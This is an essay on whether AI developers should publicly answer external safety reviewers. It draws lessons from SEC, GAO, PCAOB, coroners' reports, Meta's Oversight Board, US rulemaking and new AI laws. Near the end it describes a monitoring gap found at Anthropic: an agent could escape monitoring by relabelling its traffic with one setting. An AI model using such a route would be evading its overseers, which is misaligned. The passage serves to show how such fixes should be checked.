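*Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* (Ryans, 2021) raises another doubt, which is that some of investors' extra trust in a company's profits may come from learning that it had little to fix in its accounts. Ryans used several signals to separate important letters from routine ones, including how often investors downloaded a letter and whether its wording resembled earlier letters that had preceded corrections. On most of these signals, trust rose after the routine letters but not after the important ones. Duro and colleagues,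 who defined importance differently, found stronger effects after more substantive letters.

The SEC checks whether companies keep the promises in their replies. The Practising Law Institute describes how BestGofer, a small company, agreed in June 2023 to add missing language about its financial controls to future filings. BestGofer then left the language out, and the SEC staff wrote again. According to an older count by Audit Analytics, the SEC had sent 982 companies letters since December 2004 that ended a review without a resolution.

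Large companies must also disclose material SEC comments that have long been unresolved, and they may add their own position. PLI's *Ever Seen a Disclosure in Item 1B in Form 10-K?* (2018) calls such disclosures very unusual and gives the example of BorgWarner, a car parts maker. The SEC had sent it four letters in 2017 asking whether some of a $703.6 million asbestos charge belonged in earlier years. BorgWarner told investors about the dispute and said that its accounting was correct. Investors could therefore see the subject of the dispute and the amount involved before it was settled.

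The SEC now sends fewer letters than it did ten years ago. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that SEC staff began 1,485 exchanges about companies' regular reports in 2016, 545 in 2021 and 975 in 2024. The count for 2025 was 423 in early March 2026, but it was incomplete. PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News* reports that the SEC was about five months behind in publishing the letters. Companies still have to answer on time, but investors see their replies much later.

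### Agencies' replies to the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress. It sends the agency a draft of each report before publication, then prints the agency's comments and its own assessment of them in the final version. The agency then has 180 days by law to tell Congress what it has done about each recommendation. GAO keeps a public record of every recommendation and updates it, often for years.

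Readers of these reports can easily see when an organisation refuses to answer. The summary of GAO's *Government Performance Management* shows that four agencies agreed with the recommendations and described what they planned to do, while the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, provided no comments.

By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1. But NASA, which has to answer GAO in public like every other agency, had 46 open recommendations and over the past year had made no progress on four that GAO considered a priority. Those four included better information about the cost of its Artemis moon programme and better management of cybersecurity risks.

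The 77% of GAO recommendations that agencies carry out is much better than anything in the AI record, but it is weak evidence about the effect of public replies. Agencies might have carried out many of the recommendations anyway, because they already planned to or because GAO tends to ask for things it can get. If they would have carried out 60 of every 100 anyway, GAO would be responsible for only 17 of the 77. GAO also decides whether an agency has done enough, and it uses the rate to measure its own performance.

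Congress offers a rough comparison, because GAO makes recommendations to it too but Congress doesn't have to reply. According to FEDmanager's *GAO: Hundreds of Billions in Savings Still Sitting on the Table*, GAO has made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000, and nearly a quarter remained unresolved in April 2026. Slightly more than three quarters were therefore resolved, about the same share as for the agencies. Congress has had up to 26 years to act, though, and GAO may count a recommendation as resolved for reasons other than action. Still, if written replies were what made agencies act, one might expect a larger gap between the agencies and Congress.

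GAO's record shows the value of keeping a list. Since 2011 it has tracked 2,148 proposals for reducing overlap and waste in government. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 (72%) and partly addressed another 124. Because GAO separates the two groups, an agency gets less credit for partly addressing a proposal. The Belfer Center's researchers had to assemble a much smaller record for AI from scattered reports. Their 14% response rate isn't directly comparable with GAO's figures, because developers had less than five years to act.

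### Auditors who can keep criticism secret by fixing it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits and appends the firm's reply to the inspection report. But it initially withholds criticism of a firm's quality control, such as how the firm trains and supervises its auditors. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation*, the Board publishes this criticism only if the firm fails to address it to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

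Under this arrangement, a firm has to fix a weakness to keep it from being published, so it can't escape embarrassment just by writing a good reply. The arrangement also suits weaknesses that would be dangerous to describe before they are fixed. An AI developer could accept similar terms for a gap in its monitoring, although a year would be far too long for a fault that an intruder could exploit next week.

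Published criticisms are an incomplete record of a firm's faults. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB explains that it decides only whether the firm has made enough effort and progress on each criticism within the 12 months. A firm can therefore keep a criticism secret without having completely fixed the fault. If a firm satisfies the Board on five of six criticisms, the public sees only the sixth and may conclude that the firm has one problem, or that it is worse than a rival that satisfied the Board on all ten of its criticisms.

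The firm can also ask the SEC to review the Board's decision before the criticism becomes public. This protects the firm if the inspector is mistaken, but it leaves the outcome to two regulators whose discussions are private.

These gaps matter now because the largest firms' results have improved. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the firms have become better at auditing or the regulator has become easier to satisfy. Last year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that part. The post concludes that any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. The firms' replies would not settle the question either, because that would require inspecting the same audits again by the old standard.

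The PCAOB record also does not show whether the threat of publication makes firms fix their faults. The Board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies, so firms have strong reasons to satisfy it even when its criticism will never become public. A fair test would need similar firms that faced the same Board without the threat of publication, but the rule covers every firm the Board inspects.

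### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

A coroner in England or Wales who finds a danger that could kill more people must report it to whoever has the power to act, such as a hospital or a government department. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, either saying what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explaining why it plans no action. In most cases the Chief Coroner publishes both the report and the reply, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

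The rules of this scheme are close to what supporters want from AI developers, with a legal duty to reply, a short deadline, required contents and a public archive. Yet Patient Safety Learning reports that researchers at King's College London found no response to 1,495 reports (28%). Another 741 (14%) had only partial responses, and the remaining 58% had a full set.

Rates of published responses vary widely between organisations doing similar work. *Deaths in the NHS* (Richards, 2024) found published responses to 67% of the reports sent to the South East Coast and Yorkshire ambulance services, but to only 35% of those sent to London's. All of them had the same legal duty. Management may explain some of the difference, or London's reports may have been harder to answer.

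A hospital could have replied to the coroner without the reply reaching the public archive, so a count of published responses may understate how many organisations answered. The Chief Coroner's office therefore asks coroners to confirm which replies never came, and publishes a list of them every six months. The latest list, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (30 June 2026), gives the organisation, coroner and due date for each missing reply. It includes a report sent to NHS England, whose reply was due on 21 January.

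This list shows which organisations have not replied, as the economic argument for disclosure requires. But its readers may have little influence over those organisations. A patient who needs an ambulance, for example, can't choose a service with a better record of replying to coroners.

The response rate also doesn't measure the quality of the replies. Suppose a coroner reports that a hospital's alarm system failed, and the hospital replies that it has reminded staff to check the alarms. The reply meets the deadline and describes an action, but the alarms may fail again. Coroners have no power to ask further questions or request a progress report, and no official body monitors whether any action follows.

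Missing replies don't prove that the reports achieve nothing, since a hospital may fix the fault before the inquest ends and then fail to reply. To find out whether hospitals fixed the faults, researchers would have to go back to them and compare those that replied with those that didn't. They could more cheaply check whether response rates rose after the Chief Coroner began naming organisations, since the legal duty was the same before and after.

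### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds an Oversight Board that hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about wider rules do not, according to Dawn. Meta has committed to answering the recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, and reports on its progress twice a year. Of the five arrangements, this is the most like external review of AI, because a company set it up voluntarily and can reject the advice.

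Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix by Meta lists the status of 89 of them by subject.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
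| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

Meta counts 24% of these recommendations as complete. The appendix probably leaves out most of the recommendations Meta finished in earlier periods, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that Meta is slow. Meta had completed half of the recommendations about transparency, but only 23% of those about enforcement and 14% of those about policy. Publishing more about a rule is usually quicker than changing it or applying it better to billions of posts.

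The Oversight Board keeps its own count of the recommendations that Meta has implemented. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a continuing rise in the number fully or partly implemented, "as verified through published information". This verification makes it harder for Meta to claim work it never did. But the Board can confirm much more easily that Meta has rewritten a rule than that moderators now apply it correctly.

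Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations to Meta changed what users could say. Meta had in effect banned the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when people used it about anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. After the Board objected, Meta allowed the word in certain contexts. Meta might have changed this rule without the Board, but the published exchange links the change to the criticism.

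The Board has had much less influence over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced an overhaul of the company's rules. Meta removed some restrictions on insulting gay people and women, and stopped searching proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old system made too many mistakes, but the company gave no examples or error rates, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board replied in April with 17 recommendations. Even if Meta answers all of them on time, its January announcement changed more than the Board could through several years of advice.

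In September 2026 the Oversight Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026), even though Meta had been answering the Board's recommendations for five years. This shows that a reviewer can stay blunt while the company it criticises pays for its work, perhaps because Meta put the money in a trust and doesn't decide case by case whether to invite the Board back.

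### Follow-up and the cost of silence

Organisations publish replies in all five settings, so publication alone can't explain why some follow through more than others. The settings differ more in who checks afterwards and what happens to organisations that don't answer.

| | Who tracks follow-up | Deadline | Cost of not replying or not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC letters | SEC staff, in later reviews | Usually ten business days | More letters, disclosure of old disputes, delayed share sales |
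| GAO reports | GAO, for years | 180 days to report to Congress | Questions from Congress, which controls budgets |
| PCAOB quality control | PCAOB staff | 12 months to fix the problem | Publication of the criticism, possible penalties |
| Coroners' reports | No official body; researchers count replies | 56 days | A place on a public list |
| Oversight Board | Meta and the Board | Normally 60 days for a first reply | Public criticism by the Board |

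The most useful comparison is between SEC letters and coroners' reports, which both have short deadlines and public replies. The SEC writes back when an answer is inadequate and can delay something the company wants. A coroner can do neither, and more than a quarter of coroners' reports have no published reply. This suggests that public replies work best when the reviewer will return to the subject and has some power over the organisation, as when a court reviews an agency's answers to public comments.

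The evidence for that conclusion is still fairly thin. Researchers measured investors' reactions in one setting, completed recommendations in another and the existence of a letter in a third, so nobody can rank the five on one scale. The organisations also differ, since a listed company has lawyers whose job is to answer regulators, while an ambulance service may be short of staff. Only the SEC studies compare public with private review, and there publication came with harder-working reviewers, better-informed lawsuits and a regulator that could block a sale.

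AI developers are currently in a position most like Meta's. They submit to most reviews voluntarily, often have no deadline for a reply, and risk mainly bad publicity if they don't respond. METR reviews the same company often enough that it could keep a list of its recommendations and what happened next, as GAO does, without a new law. METR could not fine anyone, but a developer would find it harder to claim that a fix was coming soon if the problem had stayed open through three reviews.

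METR could also test the effect of publication more cleanly than the SEC studies did. Suppose a developer agreed to a review with 40 minor recommendations, none of them dangerous to disclose. METR could pick 20 at random and publish them with the developer's replies, keep the other 20 and their replies private for six months, and then check all 40. If the developer had fixed 15 of the public ones and 9 of the private ones, publication would probably explain some of the difference. The developer would know about the experiment and might neglect the private half on purpose, and its response to minor recommendations would be weak evidence of how it would handle an expensive one. But enforcement could not explain the difference, because METR would have no formal power over either half.

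## Does a reply need someone with the power to judge it?

An AI developer that gives its reviewer a poor answer usually risks at most another critical report. If a US government agency ignores serious criticism of a planned regulation, its critics can sue and a court can strike the regulation down. Few organisations face a stronger duty to reply than these agencies. The rules for AI developers are much weaker, and most don't require a reply.

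### How agencies answer public comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps of notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send written comments, often for 30 or 60 days. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. For a major rule, this statement can run to hundreds of pages, and the agency may add a separate document that sorts the comments by subject and answers them.

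The courts are responsible for much of that length. The Act doesn't explicitly tell agencies to answer comments, but it lets a court set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges came to treat an unanswered criticism as a sign that the agency hadn't thought the matter through. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules limiting which films and sports events cable companies could sell to subscribers. The FCC feared that pay television would take popular programmes from free television, but the court found that it had not shown a need for the rules. The court wrote that the opportunity to comment "is meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points raised by the public".

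According to the same decision, the agency has to reply to a comment only if the comment gives some factual or policy basis and would, if correct, call for a change to the rule. Suppose an agency expects a pollution limit to cost industry $80 million a year and bring benefits worth $100 million. It can ignore a comment that just calls the limit disastrous. But if a commenter shows that the agency used an old fuel price and that the cost is really $130 million, the agency has to change the rule or explain why it is still justified.

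By this standard, OpenAI might not have owed anyone an explanation for the eight less urgent recommendations on gpt-oss it turned down, but it would almost certainly have had to give METR a proper answer about its criteria for High capability.

The court also objected that FCC commissioners had held private talks with industry after the comment period closed. Neither the public nor a judge could review the decision if the arguments that settled it were missing from the record. Later decisions narrowed this part of the ruling, but METR's reviews have the same problem, since some objections are dropped because of correspondence that readers can't see.

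By 2015 the Supreme Court treated the duty as settled, writing in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". That case also shows how an agency can avoid the duty. The Labor Department had not invited comments before reversing its view on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Court held that it didn't have to, because it was interpreting an existing rule rather than making a new one. If a law required replies only to reviews of formal risk reports, AI developers could similarly avoid replying by moving their boldest safety claims to blog posts.

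### Ohio v. EPA

The Supreme Court based its decision in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) on a single answer that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to give. Under the Clean Air Act, states have to limit pollution that drifts into other states. Each state writes its own plan, and the EPA imposes a federal one if it rejects the state's.

In 2022 the EPA proposed to reject more than 20 states' plans for reducing ozone and replace them with one federal plan. The final federal plan covered 23 states. To decide which controls power plants and factories would need, the EPA compared what the controls cost with how much they would improve the air downwind. It set the requirements at about the point where further spending would bring little extra improvement.

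Some commenters warned that the EPA might be wrong about the state plans, and that it would need a new assessment if some states dropped out. When the EPA issued its plan in March 2023, it added a clause saying the plan would still apply to the remaining states, but it didn't explain why the same requirements would still make sense for them.

Courts then suspended the EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans, so the federal plan could no longer apply there. Those states accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address. Ohio and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to suspend the federal plan for them too, and in June 2024 it did so by five votes to four.

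Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that controls cost-effective across 23 states might not be cost-effective across 11. The EPA pointed to its clause about states dropping out. Gorsuch answered that the clause showed the EPA knew about the concern, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA's lawyers offered one in court, but judges generally consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

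Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the commenters had barely raised the point the majority relied on. The EPA had based its requirements on costs across whole industries, so losing some states might not have changed them. She also noted that the Clean Air Act lets courts overturn a rule for a procedural failure only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without that failure.

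Later events gave her some support. The appeals court let the EPA supply the missing answer, and in December 2024 the EPA published a fuller explanation of why each state's requirements did not depend on which other states took part, leaving the plan unchanged. The EPA had an interest in reaching that conclusion, so this doesn't prove the commenters were wrong. Three months later, under a new president, the agency announced it would reconsider the whole plan.

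The majority's test would be useful for AI. OpenAI's reply about its criteria for High capability showed that OpenAI knew what METR wanted, but it explained little. METR could only say so publicly, while a court could have ordered OpenAI to write a proper answer.

But in *Ohio v. EPA* the judges got an explanation rather than a better plan, and people downwind waited longer for cleaner air. Anyone designing a similar penalty for AI developers would need to decide what to delay when a developer doesn't answer its reviewers. Delaying a new model's release would mainly hurt the developer, whereas delaying a new safeguard would mainly hurt the public.

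### Do comments change rules?

E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, thought notice-and-comment was largely for show. In *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992), he wrote that it is to public participation "as Japanese Kabuki theater is to human passions". In his view, an official who really wants to know what people think will meet or phone them long before publishing a proposal. He thought the formal comments come after most of the decisions and serve mainly to build a record for the courts.

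If Elliott is right, review by a judge can make replies more of a performance, because the agency's lawyers write them to survive a lawsuit. Such replies may be long and careful without showing any willingness to reconsider. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, supports his claim about timing. It examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency proposed them, industry had well over 100 times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

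Comments change some rules, but the changes are often small, and some commenters have much more influence than others. Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined 11 rules from three agencies and found that agencies seldom made large changes. When commenters disagreed, the agency tended to listen to those who already supported its position. Golden found no undue influence by business, even though businesses wrote most of the comments at two of the agencies.

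*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, reached a different conclusion using a larger sample of over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies changed final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for anyone else. The two studies covered different agencies and measured influence differently, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

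More recent work suggests that even the apparent range of opinion can mislead an agency. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues linked comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with companies' charitable donations. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. When these nonprofits had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to what the company had written. An official might have thought that a nonprofit independently agreed with a company that had recently given it money. But companies may have donated to groups that already shared their views, so the pattern doesn't show that they bought the comments.

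Influence is hard to measure in all of these studies. An agency that expects a lawsuit may fix the weakest parts of a rule before proposing it, so the comments seem to have no effect. Or it may include a harsh requirement that it plans to drop, so the comments seem to have a large effect. AI developers could do either with a draft risk report.

In rulemaking, large companies are among the critics an agency replies to, but in AI the large company writes the reply and its critics are mostly small nonprofits. If agencies give business more attention because it has better data and can afford to sue, a right to sue would help METR much less than it helps an oil company. A reviewer that depends on a developer for access would also hesitate to sue it.

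Another possible drawback is delay. Thomas McGarity argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that fear of the courts had made rulemaking so slow that agencies were turning to informal documents instead. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found little evidence of a serious, widespread slowdown. Even so, agencies often take years over a major rule, while AI developers release new models every few months. A process built like rulemaking would often reach a decision only after the developer had replaced the model.

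### Duties to explain without a court

The US government has a lighter procedure for science. In December 2004 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a bulletin on peer review, which covers scientific assessments that agencies publish. The strictest rules apply to "highly influential" assessments, such as those that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year. For these, the agency has to publish the reviewers' report and a written response stating whether it agrees with the reviewers, what it has done or will do, and why it believes this meets their main concerns.

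An AI developer could adopt the bulletin's requirement almost word for word for its risk reports. It is more demanding than Anthropic's statement in 2025 that it largely agreed with METR, because an agency has to say what it will do and why that is enough. But the bulletin creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Reviewers who get an evasive response can complain to the agency or to the press. Part of the bulletin's force comes from the stronger procedure for making rules. If the agency later uses the assessment to justify a rule, commenters can quote the response and the agency has to answer them.

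The UK's corporate governance code relies on shareholders to judge companies' explanations. A listed company must either follow each provision or explain why it doesn't. For example, a company that lets one person serve as both chair and chief executive has to give its reasons. No regulator rules on whether the reasons are good. Investors who aren't satisfied are supposed to press the company or sell their shares.

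Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK: Is the Comply or Explain Approach Working?* (2010). Compliance with the UK's governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it frequently gave standard explanations with little detail about their own circumstances. A company might write, for instance, that its board considered the arrangement appropriate, which would be true of almost any arrangement a board had chosen. Shareholders had money at stake and could vote directors out, but they often still didn't get a proper answer.

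Good explanations did carry information. In related work, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies which departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the rest, including some that followed it mechanically. A reader who treated every departure as a bad sign would have misjudged these companies. The same probably applies to a developer that rejects a reviewer's recommendation with a good explanation. This is a reason to judge developers' explanations rather than push them all to accept every recommendation.

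The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that run very large online platforms or search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. If it doesn't follow a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative steps it has taken to fix any breach.

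The platform sends the audit and its reply to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes both within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the regulators get the complete text and the reasons for each removal. Someone with authority can therefore always read the withheld material, which deals with the difficulty that Liam Byrne's committee faced over METR's assessment of Anthropic.

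The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, though for matters such as its paid verification badges rather than a reply to an auditor. Platforms published their first audits and replies in late 2024, and it is unclear how far the duty to reply has changed their conduct. The Commission also has limited staff, so a platform may reasonably expect that nobody there will check most of its replies closely. Even so, the Act is the closest existing law to the arrangement that Charnock and colleagues want for AI developers.

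### What AI rules require after a review

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the least. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer could satisfy this part of the law by saying that two organisations had tested the model, without mentioning their findings or how it responded. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, requires an independent audit.

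The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". There are exceptions, including for developers that look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The developer sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The developer includes the evaluators' reports where they are available, and states whether the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead.

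A developer could meet that last requirement in a paragraph. It doesn't have to go through the findings one by one or explain a refusal, and the public gets at most a summary of the report. But the AI Office can ask for more information, and under the AI Act the Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. So the EU already has an official body that could judge a developer's reply, but its code doesn't require a detailed one.

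Illinois comes closest to a public exchange. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of its demanding requirements take effect on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From then on, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

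Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

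The Act doesn't require the developer to accept or refuse the recommendations, or to report on its progress. Some of the developer's reasons may reach the public anyway, because the auditor has to explain each departure and will presumably ask the developer about it. But those reasons will be in the auditor's words, and they will concern what the developer did before the audit rather than what it plans to do afterwards.

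The Act does require a reply to employees. A large developer must let safety staff report a danger anonymously and send the person who reported it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its directors every quarter. An engineer who warns privately that monitoring is failing therefore has a stronger right to an answer than an auditor who writes the same thing in a public report.

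The audit is also narrower than METR's reviews. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. If the framework promises only to monitor agents "where appropriate", the developer could pass the audit with weak monitoring. The audit might never produce a finding like METR's, that Anthropic's evidence for a safety claim was inadequate.

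Illinois officials aren't guaranteed the full text either. When they ask to see the report, the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as it safely can. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give regulators complete reports, but under the Illinois law regulators could see much the same version as the public.

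### False replies and missing ones

A developer that chooses to reply in public will still face a legal risk in Illinois. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, whether they appear in a blog post or a formal report. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

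These sums are small for the companies. The smallest developer covered has annual revenue of $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A fine of 6%, the maximum under the Digital Services Act, would be $30 million. A public finding that a company had misled people about a catastrophic risk might hurt it more than either.

The word "misleading" could cover statements that are literally true, such as Anthropic's description of how much AI had sped up its research ("not yet by a factor of 2"). If a company published a similar sentence after the Act takes effect in January 2027, the Attorney General could at least ask the company how it chose the words. The company would have a decent defence if its best estimate was below two, since the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

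Illinois has therefore banned false replies but doesn't require companies to reply. That would be enough if people assumed the worst about a silent company, as Grossman's buyers do about a silent seller, but developers' record so far shows little sign that anyone punishes them for silence. The ban could even discourage replies, since a company that says nothing about its auditor's recommendations can't be accused of misleading anyone.

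### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies already had several of the practices in place.

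The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

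The companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors are supposed to check. This may be sensible if the auditors help improve the standards, but they would then be partly auditing their own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

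The board committee may be a better judge of replies than the public. It can see confidential evidence, question executives and, through the board, replace them. The Accord makes it responsible for getting problems fixed, which is more than Illinois asks for. But an AI company's directors also want the company to succeed, and they may have approved the decisions the auditor criticises. Neither the Accord, as Mascellino describes it, nor the December deadlines call for a public report or reply, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

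| | Outside review | Must the company answer the findings? | Who receives the answer | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | Annual audit | Yes, within a month, with reasons for any refusal | The Commission and a national regulator | Yes, with redactions |
| EU code of practice for AI | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Only by saying whether evaluators' input informed its decision | The AI Office | At most in a summary |
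| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No | Nobody | No, though the redacted audit is |
| California SB 53 | Not required | No | Nobody | No |
| White House Accord | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | The board committee must ensure fixes, but no written reply is specified | The board oversees the fixes | Not required |

Illinois could close much of the gap by copying the Digital Services Act's requirement to implement each recommendation or justify refusing it. It has time to do so, because the first audits are more than a year away. The Illinois law also requires the state's emergency management agency to recommend updates to it in a yearly report, but the first report isn't due until January 2029, probably after the first audits appear.

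If developers had to publish replies, somebody would still have to decide whether each reply was good enough. The Attorney General can already penalise a developer for failing to publish a required document or for publishing a misleading one. An evasive reply that arrived on time and contained nothing false would probably escape both penalties. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would supervise auditors rather than the developers who reply to them. To deal with evasive replies, lawmakers would have to let a regulator or court send an inadequate reply back, as judges do with an agency's rule, or let the auditor publish an assessment of it.

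## What a reply must contain to be checked

A regulator, a board committee or the original reviewer could judge a reply much faster if the developer had to include certain facts. Nine such facts would supply most of what readers lacked in the exchanges over gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk reports.

| The developer gives | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The finding, in the reviewer's words | The developer answers a milder criticism |
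| Its severity, as the reviewer rated it | Ten trivial fixes hide one serious refusal |
| A decision to accept, accept in part or refuse | Readers can't tell disagreement from delay |
| The reason | Nobody can test or dispute a refusal |
| The change, described as before and after | A rewording passes for a repair |
| Evidence that the change works | Readers have only the developer's word |
| The job title of the person responsible | The finding stays with a team that can't afford the fix |
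| A date | The promise never falls due |
| What the developer withheld, and on what grounds | Readers can't tell a thin answer from a redacted one |

If OpenAI had been required to quote METR's request in full above its answer about the criteria for High capability, anyone could have seen that it had not justified those criteria.

Evidence is the hardest part to get right, because an accurate figure may not show whether the fault was fixed. During its embedded assessment at Anthropic, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Charnock and colleagues describe how an agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. A reply that Anthropic now monitored 100% of Claude Code traffic could have been accurate even if the problem remained. Useful evidence would be the result of trying the same relabelling again.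 Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers' own tests of their monitoring may use weak attacks or skip parts of the system, so a reply should describe the test as well as the score.

A developer that withholds material could pick its reason from a short list, such as the one the AI Evaluator Forum proposes for redactions. Embarrassment isn't on that list, so a developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing fact would have to give a false reason, which the reviewer could dispute.

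### Timing, rejoinders and later checks

The reply should appear next to the review, and developers usually have time to write one. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements over the automated research section on 25 March 2026, which gave Anthropic 33 days to draft answers before METR sent the final reviews on 27 April. A deadline of 30 days from receiving such a list seems reasonable. If the developer missed it, the reviewer would publish anyway and write "no reply received" beside each finding.

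That only works if the developer can't veto the review. Anthropic still had a general veto in this case, but didn't use it and redacted nothing. METR says it aims to limit developers' control to redactions in future.

The reviewer could then add one short rejoinder, marking each answer as settled, partly settled or open. When a promised fix is due, the reviewer would repeat the original test and publish the result in the same place. A later change to the system can undo a fix, so one check may not be enough. Reviewers could also look at the records behind a reply. Apollo Research has proposed assessments of whole training runs that would cover how the developer responded to warning signs.

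These checks take reviewers' time as well. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in but needed six, because they went back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in earlier drafts. Short-staffed reviewers could recheck every significant finding and a random sample of the minor ones.

A reply rule would also have to specify whose findings count. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes contracted evaluators from independent ones and argues that policy discussions often overlook the latter. A rule that covered only contracted reviewers would let a developer ignore a university team that found the same fault without the developer's permission. But a developer can't write a nine-part answer to every complaint about a chatbot. The rule could borrow American courts' test for public comments and require replies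 only to findings that come with evidence and would warrant a change if correct.

### Testing one claim at a time

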